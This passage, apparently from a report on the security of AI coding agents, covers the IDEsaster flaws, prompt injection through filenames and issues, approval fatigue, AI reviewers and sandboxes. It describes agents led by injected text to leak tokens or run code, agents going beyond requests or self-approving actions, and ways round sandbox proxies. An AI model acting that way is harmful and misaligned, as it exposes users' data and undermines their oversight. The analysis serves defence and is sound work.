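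Protecting files by type or location is more practical. Version 1.104 of Visual Studio Code, which Microsoft released two weeks before Willison's article, required users to confirm edits to common system folders, many hidden configuration files and anything outside the project. Those categories probably cover the settings of many other agents without naming them. The rule applies only to agents that Visual Studio Code controls, so an agent running in a separate terminal follows its own vendor's rules.

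Microsoft's current guide, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, acknowledges this limit and tells users not to assume that a setting for one *harness* (the conventional software around a model) protects another. The advice is sound, but to follow it Ana has to understand several permission systems and how they affect one another.

Willison concluded that he should routinely run agents in a locked-down container, an isolated environment with its own view of the file system. If two agents run in separate containers, neither can reach the other's settings unless someone deliberately shares them. But the agents may still need to work on the same project, and both could then reach any control files inside it.

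### Ordinary features that react to files

An agent can also cause harm without changing any agent's permissions. Many code editor features read a file and then act on it, for example by loading a tool or contacting a server. Workspace Trust exists because a stranger's project can exploit those features. An agent can write the same kind of file inside a project that the user already trusts.

Ari Marzouk, one of the researchers credited in the Copilot advisory, spent six months looking for problems of this kind in AI-assisted editors. He named his study IDEsaster, after IDE (integrated development environment), the term for a code editor with built-in development tools. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that he had found more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which had CVE identifiers. According to BeyondMachines, they affected more than ten leading products, including every product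 he tested. The affected products included Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Zed, Gemini CLI and Claude Code.

An AI-assisted editor usually consists of an agent added to an older editor. Marzouk argued that vendors had considered attacks on the agent but had left the older editor out of their *threat models*, which are designers' accounts of who might attack a system, how, and which parts attackers could misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* quotes him as saying, "They treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years".

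If a feature has been around for years, that is some evidence that it is safe, as long as the conditions of its use stay the same. Suppose an editor runs whatever checking tool a project's settings specify. For years, those settings came from the user, a colleague, or a stranger whose folder the user had agreed to trust. Once an agent can write the settings, text on a web page that the agent reads may influence them too. Similarly, the code in Hardy's compiler was correct, but it became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission.

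GitHub's own investigation found an example that involved no file edit. Visual Studio Code had a list of trusted websites, which its developers had created to protect a different feature. The agent's tool for fetching web pages used the same list to decide when it could skip the user's confirmation. The check also matched addresses too loosely, so it accepted some that were not on the list, and Stepankin showed that the agent could send a secret access token to an outside site. The developers separated the two features and required the user's confirmation before the tool fetched an unfamiliar address. The loose matching was an ordinary bug, but reusing the list was closer to the mistake Marzouk described, because nobody had designed the list to limit where an agent could send data.

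Several of the products in Marzouk's counts are built on the same editor, and Resilient Cyber, in its notes on an interview with him, traces the vulnerabilities to this shared layer. One risky feature can produce a separate finding in each product that inherits it, so the total does not represent 30 independent mistakes. The possible harm also differed among affected products, from leaking data to running an attacker's code. His total may well include CVE-2025-53773, since Microsoft credited him for it.

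The finding that every tested product had such a flaw is more informative than the total. Marzouk chose well-known products rather than a random sample, so the finding doesn't establish that every AI-assisted editor had one. But companies with different agents and models had made the same omission, which is hard to attribute to one careless team. Marzouk told The Hacker News that this surprised him most. By the time of the Resilient Cyber interview, he was working at Microsoft, which makes one of the affected products.

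Marzouk proposed a principle he called "Secure for AI", under which designers would review existing features on the assumption that an agent might operate them. The principle extends the reasoning behind secure-by-default design, which Zed's developers used when they decided what should happen if a user does nothing. Designers would also ask what happens if an agent uses a feature while following a stranger's instructions. Marzouk concluded that vendors could reduce the problem but not eliminate it in the short term. A lasting solution would require them to redesign how editors let agents read, write and act inside projects.

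Such a review would be difficult for an editor with thousands of extensions. The limit Imms described for the trust dialog applies here too, and no developer at Microsoft can list every file that acts as a control on Ana's machine. Removing the features would also be unattractive, since agents rely on many of them to build and test code.

Marzouk expects the same gap in the automated systems that companies use to build, test and release software. That is plausible because those systems also take instructions from project files, but his counts come from programming tools.

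An agent can run a project's code without the model being involved. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes eight flaws that Manifold Security disclosed in September 2026 in seven command-line agents. The agents' routine start-up checks ran a command supplied by the project, in some cases before the user had answered the trust question.

### Patches and warnings

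Vendors usually released a patch when an agent had clearly got past a check meant to stop it. Microsoft did so for CVE-2025-53773, and OpenAI for the command that Codex misjudged. OpenAI also patched a start-up flaw in its desktop version of Codex. In its advisory of 1 September, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026), the company lists the corrected versions and acknowledges that a project, as soon as the user opened it, could run a program outside the sandbox without a trust prompt, an approval prompt or any interaction with a model.

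In the advisory, OpenAI tells people who cannot update yet to avoid opening folders from an attacker that still contain untrusted project data. Users can follow that advice only if they already suspect the folder, but it is a reasonable stopgap alongside the patch OpenAI provided.

Microsoft's documentation relies more heavily on the user's judgement. Before trusting an unfamiliar project, users are supposed to check its tasks, the commands that start MCP servers and other configuration that can run programs. A programmer who knows where to look could do this for a small project. But according to Visual Studio Magazine, commenters in the January 2026 argument over Workspace Trust observed that more non-developers were using the editor through AI tools. These users are less likely to recognise a dangerous build setting.

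### Does Workspace Trust already cover the risk?

The security company Tenable found that Copilot Chat could follow instructions in the name of a file in the user's project. Microsoft declined to treat this prompt injection as a vulnerability. The method did not work every time, and some of the resulting actions still needed the user's approval.

Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records that the company first contacted GitHub about the problem on 9 July 2025. GitHub wanted the report submitted through a bug-reporting service that Tenable said it could not use, so Tenable sent it to Microsoft on 6 August instead. On 3 October, Microsoft replied that it did not consider the behaviour a security vulnerability because it matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. Tenable reproduced the problem again on 20 October, and two days later Microsoft said it was passing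 the information to its engineers. The advisory states that no fix will be released.

Microsoft had a serious argument. The file in Tenable's test came with the project, and the agent would not run until the user had trusted that project. In October 2025, trusting a folder also allowed its tasks to start automatically. A malicious author whose folder Ana had trusted could therefore run code on her machine without Copilot, and had little need to trick an AI model into doing it.

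This argument has since weakened. In February 2026, Visual Studio Code stopped starting tasks automatically by default, so a task in a trusted folder now starts automatically only if the user allows it. It can now be easier for an attacker to put instructions in the folder for an agent to follow.

The argument also treats the folder's authors as one party, although a large project may include text from many contributors, copied documents and sample data. Someone reviewing a proposed change for dangerous code might ignore a file name. Before agents, ignoring it was usually safe because programs did not treat file names as instructions.

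Some of the text an agent reads comes from outside the folder. In Stepankin's tests for GitHub, the malicious instructions were in an issue, a public comment page where people report problems with a project. Strangers can write whatever they like in an issue, even when the project itself is trustworthy, and the editor can't use Ana's decision about the folder to judge whether to trust them. Microsoft's reply to Tenable was about text inside the project, so it isn't a general answer to prompt injection.

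Microsoft's documentation now states that trust permits access or execution, but "it doesn't certify that every result or action is safe", a distinction missing from the reply. Microsoft also warns on the same page that content an agent retrieves is not automatically a trustworthy instruction, even when it comes from a service the user has authorised. On this account, Ana's trust in a folder permits an agent to work there, but does not mean she has agreed to let it follow any instructions in the folder's files.

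Microsoft had acted differently over CVE-2025-53773, issuing an advisory and a patch. That flaw also affected people who had trusted the folder they were working in, since Copilot's agent did not run in Restricted Mode then either. The two decisions are compatible if Microsoft counts it as a vulnerability when an agent escapes its approval rules, but not when an agent follows a bad instruction while the rules still apply. That distinction would be workable, but it would leave users relying almost entirely on approval prompts for protection, and Tenable noted that users may approve actions rapidly without fully understanding them.

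Another difficulty is that trust in a folder persists when its contents change. When an agent edits a trusted folder, its new files receive the trust that Ana gave to the original authors. Visual Studio Code is more cautious about changes to some MCP servers. According to Microsoft, the editor can prompt the user again when the configuration changes for a server the user set up outside the project, but servers configured inside the project inherit the folder's trust. The editor's developers have not applied this change check to the folder as a whole, where it would probably produce a great many prompts.

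The Eclipse Foundation, which oversees the open-source editor platform Theia, reached a different conclusion about file names and recorded a similar problem as a vulnerability. The foundation's *Indirect Prompt Injection via Adversarial Workspace File and Directory Names* attributes the problem to an agent that processed file and folder names without distinguishing them from its own instructions. This doesn't fully contradict Microsoft's position, because some of Theia's AI features also worked in untrusted folders, so Theia's developers could not have replied that the user had already accepted the risk.

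Windsurf, an AI-assisted editor based on Visual Studio Code, gave Tenable an answer closer to Microsoft's. According to Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename*, Windsurf was still considering a solution in September 2025 and believed that Workspace Trust partly mitigated the problem. Tenable objected that users who decline to trust a folder lose the AI features. Windsurf had not released a fix when Tenable published its advisory on 14 October.

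Tenable had suggested a narrower change, requiring the user's approval before Windsurf's agent read a web page. The agent could still have followed instructions in a malicious file name, but the user would have had a chance to stop it from sending information to an unfamiliar site. GitHub had already made much the same change to Copilot's web tools after Stepankin's tests, for users who had trusted their folders.

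## Approval prompts and what they can show

Approval prompts like the one Tenable suggested for Windsurf are the usual remedy when nobody can be sure what an agent will do. Ana's approval of a request shows that she decided to allow that particular action, which a check on her account cannot show. But her decision is only as good as her understanding of the request, and late in a long session she may have stopped reading the prompts.

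### What a prompt shows

Most agents ask for approval of only some of their actions. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot prompts the user before potentially destructive actions. In Visual Studio Code, which actions need approval depends on the permission level the user picks, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. "Manual", the default, requires confirmation for anything the user's settings don't already approve. With "Assisted", an AI model judges each tool call, and the user sees only those it doesn't approve. "Allow all" runs everything.

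An approval prompt shows the command, file or destination involved. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* explains that the user can allow the tool call once or skip it, but usually can't correct it. If Ana agrees with an action but not with the folder it would affect, she has to skip the call and tell the agent what to change.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that ChatGPT's Actions feature and the agent Manus asked for permission by default without giving any context. Most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, which programmers can often judge but other people usually can't. Some products show a before-and-after comparison, but only for file edits.

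Commands are harder to display than file edits. The harness can show what an edit will change because it has both versions of the file, but before a command runs it can show only the command's text. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. Eighty reports involved auto-approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

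### Once, always and saved rules

Many products let users save an approval. In Visual Studio Code, users choose which terminal commands a saved approval covers and how long it lasts, according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*.

| Ana's choice | What can run later without a prompt |
|---|---|
| This exact command, for this session | The same command, until the conversation ends |
| Any command with this beginning, in this project | Every command in the project that starts the same way |
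| All commands, always | Every terminal command in every future session |

A user who allows an action once can see what that action is. Saving a rule also approves later actions that nobody has proposed yet, which the agent may choose after reading text written by a stranger.

Users can easily write a broader rule than they intend. Ana might allow every command that begins with the name of a programming language, because her agent uses that language to run tests. But the program that runs the language will run any code it receives, so her rule permits almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule approving commands in advance. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules like Ana's, which Anthropic considers essentially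 equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Zed limits the problem slightly by offering to save a pattern only when it can extract a safe one. For tools from MCP servers, the user can save a decision only for the whole tool.

### Why the phone model strains

Smartphones made this kind of prompt familiar. When a map app asks for the user's location, the prompt is for one resource, and the user has usually just done something that explains the request. An app needs only a handful of such resources, so the user can decide on each.

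Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain why neither of the two ways phones ask for permission suits an agent. Asking for everything at installation fails because nobody can list an agent's needs in advance. Asking at the moment of use works when requests are rare, but an agent may make many. To book a flight, it might need Ana's name, date of birth, calendar, passport and payment card, and it might send them to several tools. If it asked for approval each time, using it could take Ana as much effort as filling in the form herself.

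Phone-style prompts that cover each resource separately can also hide the decision that matters, which is whether the agent may combine those resources. Ana may be happy for the agent to read her passport details and to contact a hotel, without wanting the hotel to have her passport number.

### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested how five commercial agents handled permissions in late May and early June 2026. They chose the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote machine. (The paper also surveys 21 research systems.)

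The researchers set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account. Where the agent allowed it, they granted a few permissions, such as access to one folder or to a Gmail account created for the experiment. They gave the agent tasks that needed those permissions and repeated the tasks under every available setting. They then revoked the access and checked whether the agent still had it.

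The agents tended to ask for approval either very often or hardly at all. Four of them relied at least partly on frequent prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they could not set any permissions for the remote browser, and the agent freely opened Gmail. Agents that did not ask the user generally relied on an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control. Codex made this review most visible, through a setting that was off by default but applied to every tool in the session once turned on.

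The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

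An unsent draft does little harm, and a user who asks for one has arguably agreed to it. But a user who wanted to confirm every draft had no setting to require this. The chatbot's explanation also can't establish that the user consented, because a program should not decide whether its own actions are permitted.

Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, the app had no control for taking that access back. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when the user reopened them. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to remove the access permanently were to use the operating system's own controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

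Michael and Roesner covered only two companies and could observe their products only from outside, and those products change quickly. Anthropic has since announced AI review as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps, so its users now have some notice that a model may approve actions for them.

### How people answer

People who see the same kind of prompt repeatedly pay less attention to it, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would accept most of them.

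In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

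Anthropic published these figures while making AI review the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a programmer protecting a real database would probably be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may include those who clicked fastest from the start.

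Developers describe themselves as more attentive. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Focusing on requests that look risky is sensible, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

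Salerno and colleagues recommend that designers not treat repeated approval as a sign of a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to rule out a whole approach, because if a user refuses one command, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing.

Experienced users may prefer to watch an agent's work and step in rather than approve each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on auto-approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

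In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside software to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. In a second group, an AI reviewer let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

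The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and the second 53.9%. The third blocked only about 40%, even though its members had written their own rules. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133.

The second group's result raises doubts about combining AI review with human judgement. The reviewer correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Yan counted anything outside the original request as overreach, so some participants may have wanted what they approved, such as a lounge pass. That explanation is less convincing for the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, which 36% of the group allowed.

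### How small error rates accumulate

Even a good reviewer will eventually miss something. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a reviewer catches each harmful request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of catching all *k* harmful requests is *p*^*k*, so the chance of missing at least one is 1 − *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.95, the results are:

| Harmful requests (*k*) | Calculation | Chance of missing at least one |
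|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.95 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.95^10 | 40% |
| 50 | 1 − 0.95^50 | 92% |

Here *k* counts harmful requests, not prompts. Most sessions probably contain none, so *k* = 50 would be more realistic for a large company over several months than for Ana in an afternoon.

Assuming a constant probability *p* of catching a harmful request is optimistic, because reviewers tire. If a reviewer catches each of the first five harmful requests with probability 0.95 and each of the next five with probability 0.80, the chance of missing at least one of the ten rises from 40% to 75%. Anthropic's testers started with a catch rate far below 0.95, and it fell further.

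An AI reviewer doesn't tire, and in the same experiment its performance stayed the same however long the session ran. But if it misjudges one kind of request, it will probably misjudge similar ones too, so its misses may come in clusters.

### AI reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of AI review. The agent can read files, search and edit inside the project without review. For most other actions, a separate model checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks anything the first flags.

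The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's designers withheld the agent's own explanations so the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. They also withheld tool results, where a stranger's instructions would normally arrive. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

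Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees. The reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might decide to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer would treat the request as permission without checking whether it covered something so drastic. Ana's lost drafts are similar, since she had asked for a tidy folder.

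*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test published in April 2026, focused on this weakness, using 128 scenarios in which the user's goal was clear but the limits on the agent's actions were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which never reached the reviewer. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday work, although people commonly describe a task in a sentence without stating its limits.

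Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer, and the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, supplied the attacks. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own modes, and another AI model graded the harm.

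Auto mode's most impressive test result is weak evidence that its reviewer works well. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all of these attacks.

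### Predicting the user's answer

Software could also learn how a particular user would answer. Wu and colleagues studied this with 205 people in the United States, who imagined they were training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data by choosing one of four options: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. Five questions included data that the task did not need, and every question came with a warning that the assistant might collect too much.

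Still, 97% of participants gave away more than necessary at least once, and nobody gave exactly the right permissions throughout. When participants mistakenly believed the task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's decisions from their own earlier answers and those of people with similar preferences. They tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants.

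| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All requests, using the person's full history | 85.1% |
| Only the 25.9% of requests where the model was most confident | 94.4% |
| All requests, with history from one to four earlier queries | 77.7% |
| All requests, with no history | 66.9% |

These percentages overstate how well the models performed. About 69% of the decisions in the test were grants, so a program that granted every request would have been more accurate than the model with no history. It would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private, so the rate of wrong grants matters more than accuracy. The full model granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Using only its most confident predictions reduced the errors but left the user to decide nearly three-quarters of the requests.

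The test also included only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the cases in which people wanted to be asked again, which are probably the hardest to predict. The model was meant to predict what people chose, so a perfect version would reproduce their oversharing. Wu and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept.

Some decisions depend on facts that no history contains. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages an inbox and receives a request for the details of a family reunion. The sender may or may not be a relative, and perhaps only the user knows. Brigham and colleagues built a system for comparing ways of involving the user and tried six permission assistants in three scenarios. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI help could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in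 every situation. They simulated three kinds of user, so the comparison can show what happens if people respond in certain ways, but not how often real people do.

### Consent and interruption

Prompts have an advantage that error rates don't measure. If Ana approves a deletion, her approval is evidence that she had a chance to prevent it, which matters when somebody has to be held responsible for the loss. Prompts can also expose a misunderstanding before it does damage. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described an agent that asked to delete an entire drive. The practitioner didn't need to understand the agent's reasoning to know that something had gone wrong.

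A recorded approval is weak evidence of consent if the user clicked without reading the prompt, and it may mainly help the vendor blame the user. A prompt also can't guarantee that a person answered it, because other software may be able to click "Allow".

AI review frees people to do other things. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. With fewer prompts, people could also give each one more attention. The objection is that the reviewer's approval is not Ana's consent. Anthropic itself advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

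Having people check every command alongside auto mode would add little protection if they behaved like Anthropic's testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

People seem to pay more attention when approving a plan than when approving a single action. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans submitted for approval. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are evidently reading them. Users can judge a plan by whether it matches what they want done, but to judge a command they often have to predict what a computer will do. However, an agent can still depart from a plan after the user approves it. Microsoft explains in its guide to agent safety that approval determines whether an action can run without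 asking, while a sandbox determines what the resulting process can reach.

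## Protected files and sandboxes

An approval prompt protects Ana only if she reads it, so vendors have added controls that apply the same rules throughout a long session. Some protect files that an agent should not change without asking. Others use the operating system to limit what an agent's commands can reach, whether or not anyone is watching.

### Which files need extra approval

Visual Studio Code lets users list file name patterns, and it asks for confirmation before an agent's editing tool saves a change to a matching file. Microsoft added this kind of check after the 2025 Copilot flaw. The example in Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes* lets the agent edit any file without confirmation except a project's editor settings and files that commonly hold passwords and access tokens.

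Snowflake, a data-storage company with its own coding agent, protects more files by default. The list in its *Permission modes* also includes files that name the packages a project depends on, files that control how the project is built, and the folder where Git, the standard tool for recording a project's history, keeps its records. Editing the package list can change whose code Ana's computer downloads, and editing a build file can change what runs the next time she builds the project.

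No such list is likely to be complete, because what a file can do depends on the programs that read it, not on its name. Suppose Ana's editor has an extension that reads a file of formatting rules, and a new version lets that file choose which program does the formatting. The file can now start a program on her machine, but its name hasn't changed and the editor's developers may never hear about it. With thousands of extensions in use, a change like this could happen at any time.

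Users can also make a file sensitive by accident. Anthropic warns that if a user lets a script inside the project run without the usual limits, Claude Code may be able to edit that script.

A longer list of protected files also means more prompts for people to click through, because agents change package lists and build files in the course of ordinary work. According to Visual Studio Code's guide, the check misses some changes made by commands and doesn't stop an agent from reading a protected file. Some auto-approval options skip the check altogether.

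### How the operating system enforces a sandbox

Suppose Ana asks her agent to run the project's tests. Without a sandbox, the harness starts the test command with all the permissions of her account. In a sandbox, the operating system restricts the process's file and network access from the moment it starts, and the process cannot remove those restrictions.

Anthropic builds Claude Code's sandbox on Seatbelt, which comes with macOS, and on bubblewrap, a free tool for Linux. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a sandbox built on the same two tools, so the products differ mainly in the rules they set for the operating system to enforce. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox has no direct network connection. Its traffic must go through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that passes on connections to approved sites and refuses others.

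The limits also apply to every process the command starts. A test command might start a package manager, which might run scripts by people Ana has never heard of. An approval rule checks only the text of the original command, whereas the operating system checks what each of these processes tries to open.

A sandbox adds a second condition to Lampson's access matrix *A*. Let *B*[p, o] be the rights over object *o* that the sandbox leaves to process *p*. A request by subject *s* to use right *r* succeeds only when

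*r* ∈ *A*[s, o] and *r* ∈ *B*[p, o].

Suppose Ana has set up a sandbox that lets commands write only in the project folder, blocks access to her password file and allows connections to one package site.

| What the test command tries | Allowed for Ana's account? | Allowed by the sandbox? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save test results in the project | yes | yes | It succeeds |
| Read Ana's passwords | yes | no | It fails |
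| Contact an unfamiliar website | yes | no | It fails, or Ana gets a prompt |
| Change the machine settings | no | no | It fails |

The operating system used to allow the request for the password file because it came from Ana's account. With the sandbox, the system can refuse the request without determining whether Ana or the agent initiated it. The sandbox can only remove permissions, so a badly written rule can't give the command more access than Ana has.

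When the operating system refuses a request, the command gets an error, and the agent can try something else or ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* explains that Copilot's command-line version shows a prompt describing the command and the proposed retry. Ana's approval covers only that attempt, although the prompt can also offer to turn off the sandbox for the rest of the session. A command outside the sandbox still runs under her ordinary account and gains no administrator rights.

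These exceptions return the decision to Ana, and she may already have made it without realising. In Claude Code, a saved rule that approves a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox without another prompt. A rule as broad as the one Ana wrote for her programming language removes much of the sandbox's protection. Users can turn these retries off, and Microsoft recommends giving a blocked command access to the specific file or site it needs rather than running it outside the sandbox.

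### Different defaults

Two products can both offer "sandboxing" and protect quite different things. The documentation for Claude Code and for Copilot's command-line version describes these defaults once the sandbox is on:

| | Claude Code | Copilot, command line |
|---|---|---|
| Files that commands can read | Almost everything on the computer | The project and its repository, plus developer tools' settings and caches |
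| Files that commands can change | The project and a temporary folder, with some exceptions | The project, Git's records and shared build caches |
| Internet access | New sites need approval | Any site |
| MCP servers on the same machine | Outside the sandbox | Inside the sandbox |

To leak a secret, a program has to read it and then send it somewhere. By default, Claude Code restricts sending but lets commands read most files, while Copilot restricts reading but leaves the network open. Anthropic says effective sandboxing needs both limits. Copilot's defaults look riskier for package-site access tokens, because the developer-tool settings that commands can read may include them. GitHub provides switches to block access to both those settings and the network.

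A list of approved sites controls network access only roughly. Claude Code's proxy normally checks the site name a program gives it and doesn't inspect the encrypted contents. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to get around this check, and that allowing a broad site such as GitHub can create a way to send data out. If Ana allows GitHub so that her agent can download a library, code in the sandbox might also be able to send her data to a stranger's account there.

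By default, Zed runs its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools in a sandbox that blocks network requests and changes outside the project. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Copilot's desktop app are off until the user turns them on. Microsoft still labels agent sandboxing in Visual Studio Code a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows.

The products also behave differently when the sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code runs commands without it, but an administrator can change this so that the program won't start. Copilot's desktop app won't run a command if the operating system can't enforce the limits the user chose. Blocking the command will annoy some people, but a user who has turned on a sandbox presumably wants to know when it isn't there.

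Anthropic's documentation has no figures for how many prompts the sandbox saves or how many tasks it causes to fail, so its effect on everyday work is hard to judge. It could save many prompts, since Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking. But the documentation also has a long troubleshooting section. Docker, a popular program for running software in isolated containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox. Most database clients don't either, and on macOS some common ways of connecting to Git servers fail. Anthropic's solution to several of these problems is to run the affected tool outside the sandbox, so the sandbox may cover little of the work of a programmer who needs many such tools.

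### What the sandbox does not cover

Microsoft and Anthropic both sandbox the commands an agent runs, but not its built-in file tools. These tools are part of the harness and don't start a separate process that the operating system could restrict. If a user blocks a password file in Claude Code's sandbox settings, commands can no longer read it, but the agent's file-reading tool still can unless the user adds a separate permission rule. Likewise, the list of sites that commands may contact doesn't apply to the tool for fetching web pages.

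Turning on the sandbox can also remove prompts that Ana wanted. In the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, Claude Code lets a command change project files even when the editing tool would have to ask first. Microsoft says Copilot may also approve a sandboxed command before checking the user's rules, so the command can run without a prompt even if Ana has a rule requiring one.

The argument for doing this is that the sandbox limits the damage. That is a good argument for Ana's holiday photos, which are outside the project, but a weaker one for the project itself, because the agent needs to change files there and some of those files control other programs.

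Anthropic deals with part of this problem by also protecting certain files inside the project. A sandboxed command cannot change Claude Code's own settings, the scripts that run when a terminal opens, or the folders where Visual Studio Code and another family of editors keep project settings. Users can't exempt individual files without turning off the sandbox's file limits completely. Because the list includes other companies' settings, protecting these files also makes it harder for one agent to loosen the restrictions on another, the problem Rehberger described in 2025.

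The files Anthropic describes as protected do not include package lists or ordinary build files. Snowflake's agent asks before editing many of these, which works because a person can approve the edit. A sandbox that always blocked these edits would stop the agent from doing a lot of legitimate programming.

Credentials need different treatment because an agent often has to use them. If Ana wants the agent to upload her changes, some program has to prove to the server that she has permission. Microsoft warns that its sandbox does not protect credentials the user deliberately supplies.

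GitHub reduces this risk by giving commands a meaningless placeholder instead of the real credential. When a command contacts an approved service, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. For Git, it does this only for the original server and repository. Commands never have the real credential, so they can't leak it, and a stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere. This is fairly close to the capabilities that Hardy preferred.

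But a program can misuse a permission without seeing the secret that grants it. If the agent can upload to Ana's repository, it can upload something harmful. Microsoft advises users to check both what an action will do and which service it will reach, because an approved service may allow changes and deployments as well as reading.

### Files that leave the sandbox

A sandbox restricts the processes inside it, but not outside processes that later run the files they write. Suppose the agent changes a build script while working inside a sandbox. The next day, Ana builds the project from her own terminal. Her build tool isn't in the sandbox, so it runs the changed script with all her permissions, even though the operating system has enforced every sandbox limit correctly.

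Docker's documentation page *Workspace trust* describes its sandboxes for agents, not the Visual Studio Code feature of the same name. Agents in these sandboxes can change anything in the project folder without asking, and by default the changes appear immediately on the *host*, the user's ordinary system outside the sandbox. Docker advises users to review the changed files before trusting them, as they would a pull request (a proposed change to a project) from an untrusted contributor.

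The files to worry about are those that run during routine work, including build scripts, editor tasks and *Git hooks*, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as when a programmer records changes. Configuration for automated build systems takes effect when Ana uploads the project, often on her employer's servers, where the sandbox on her laptop has no effect.

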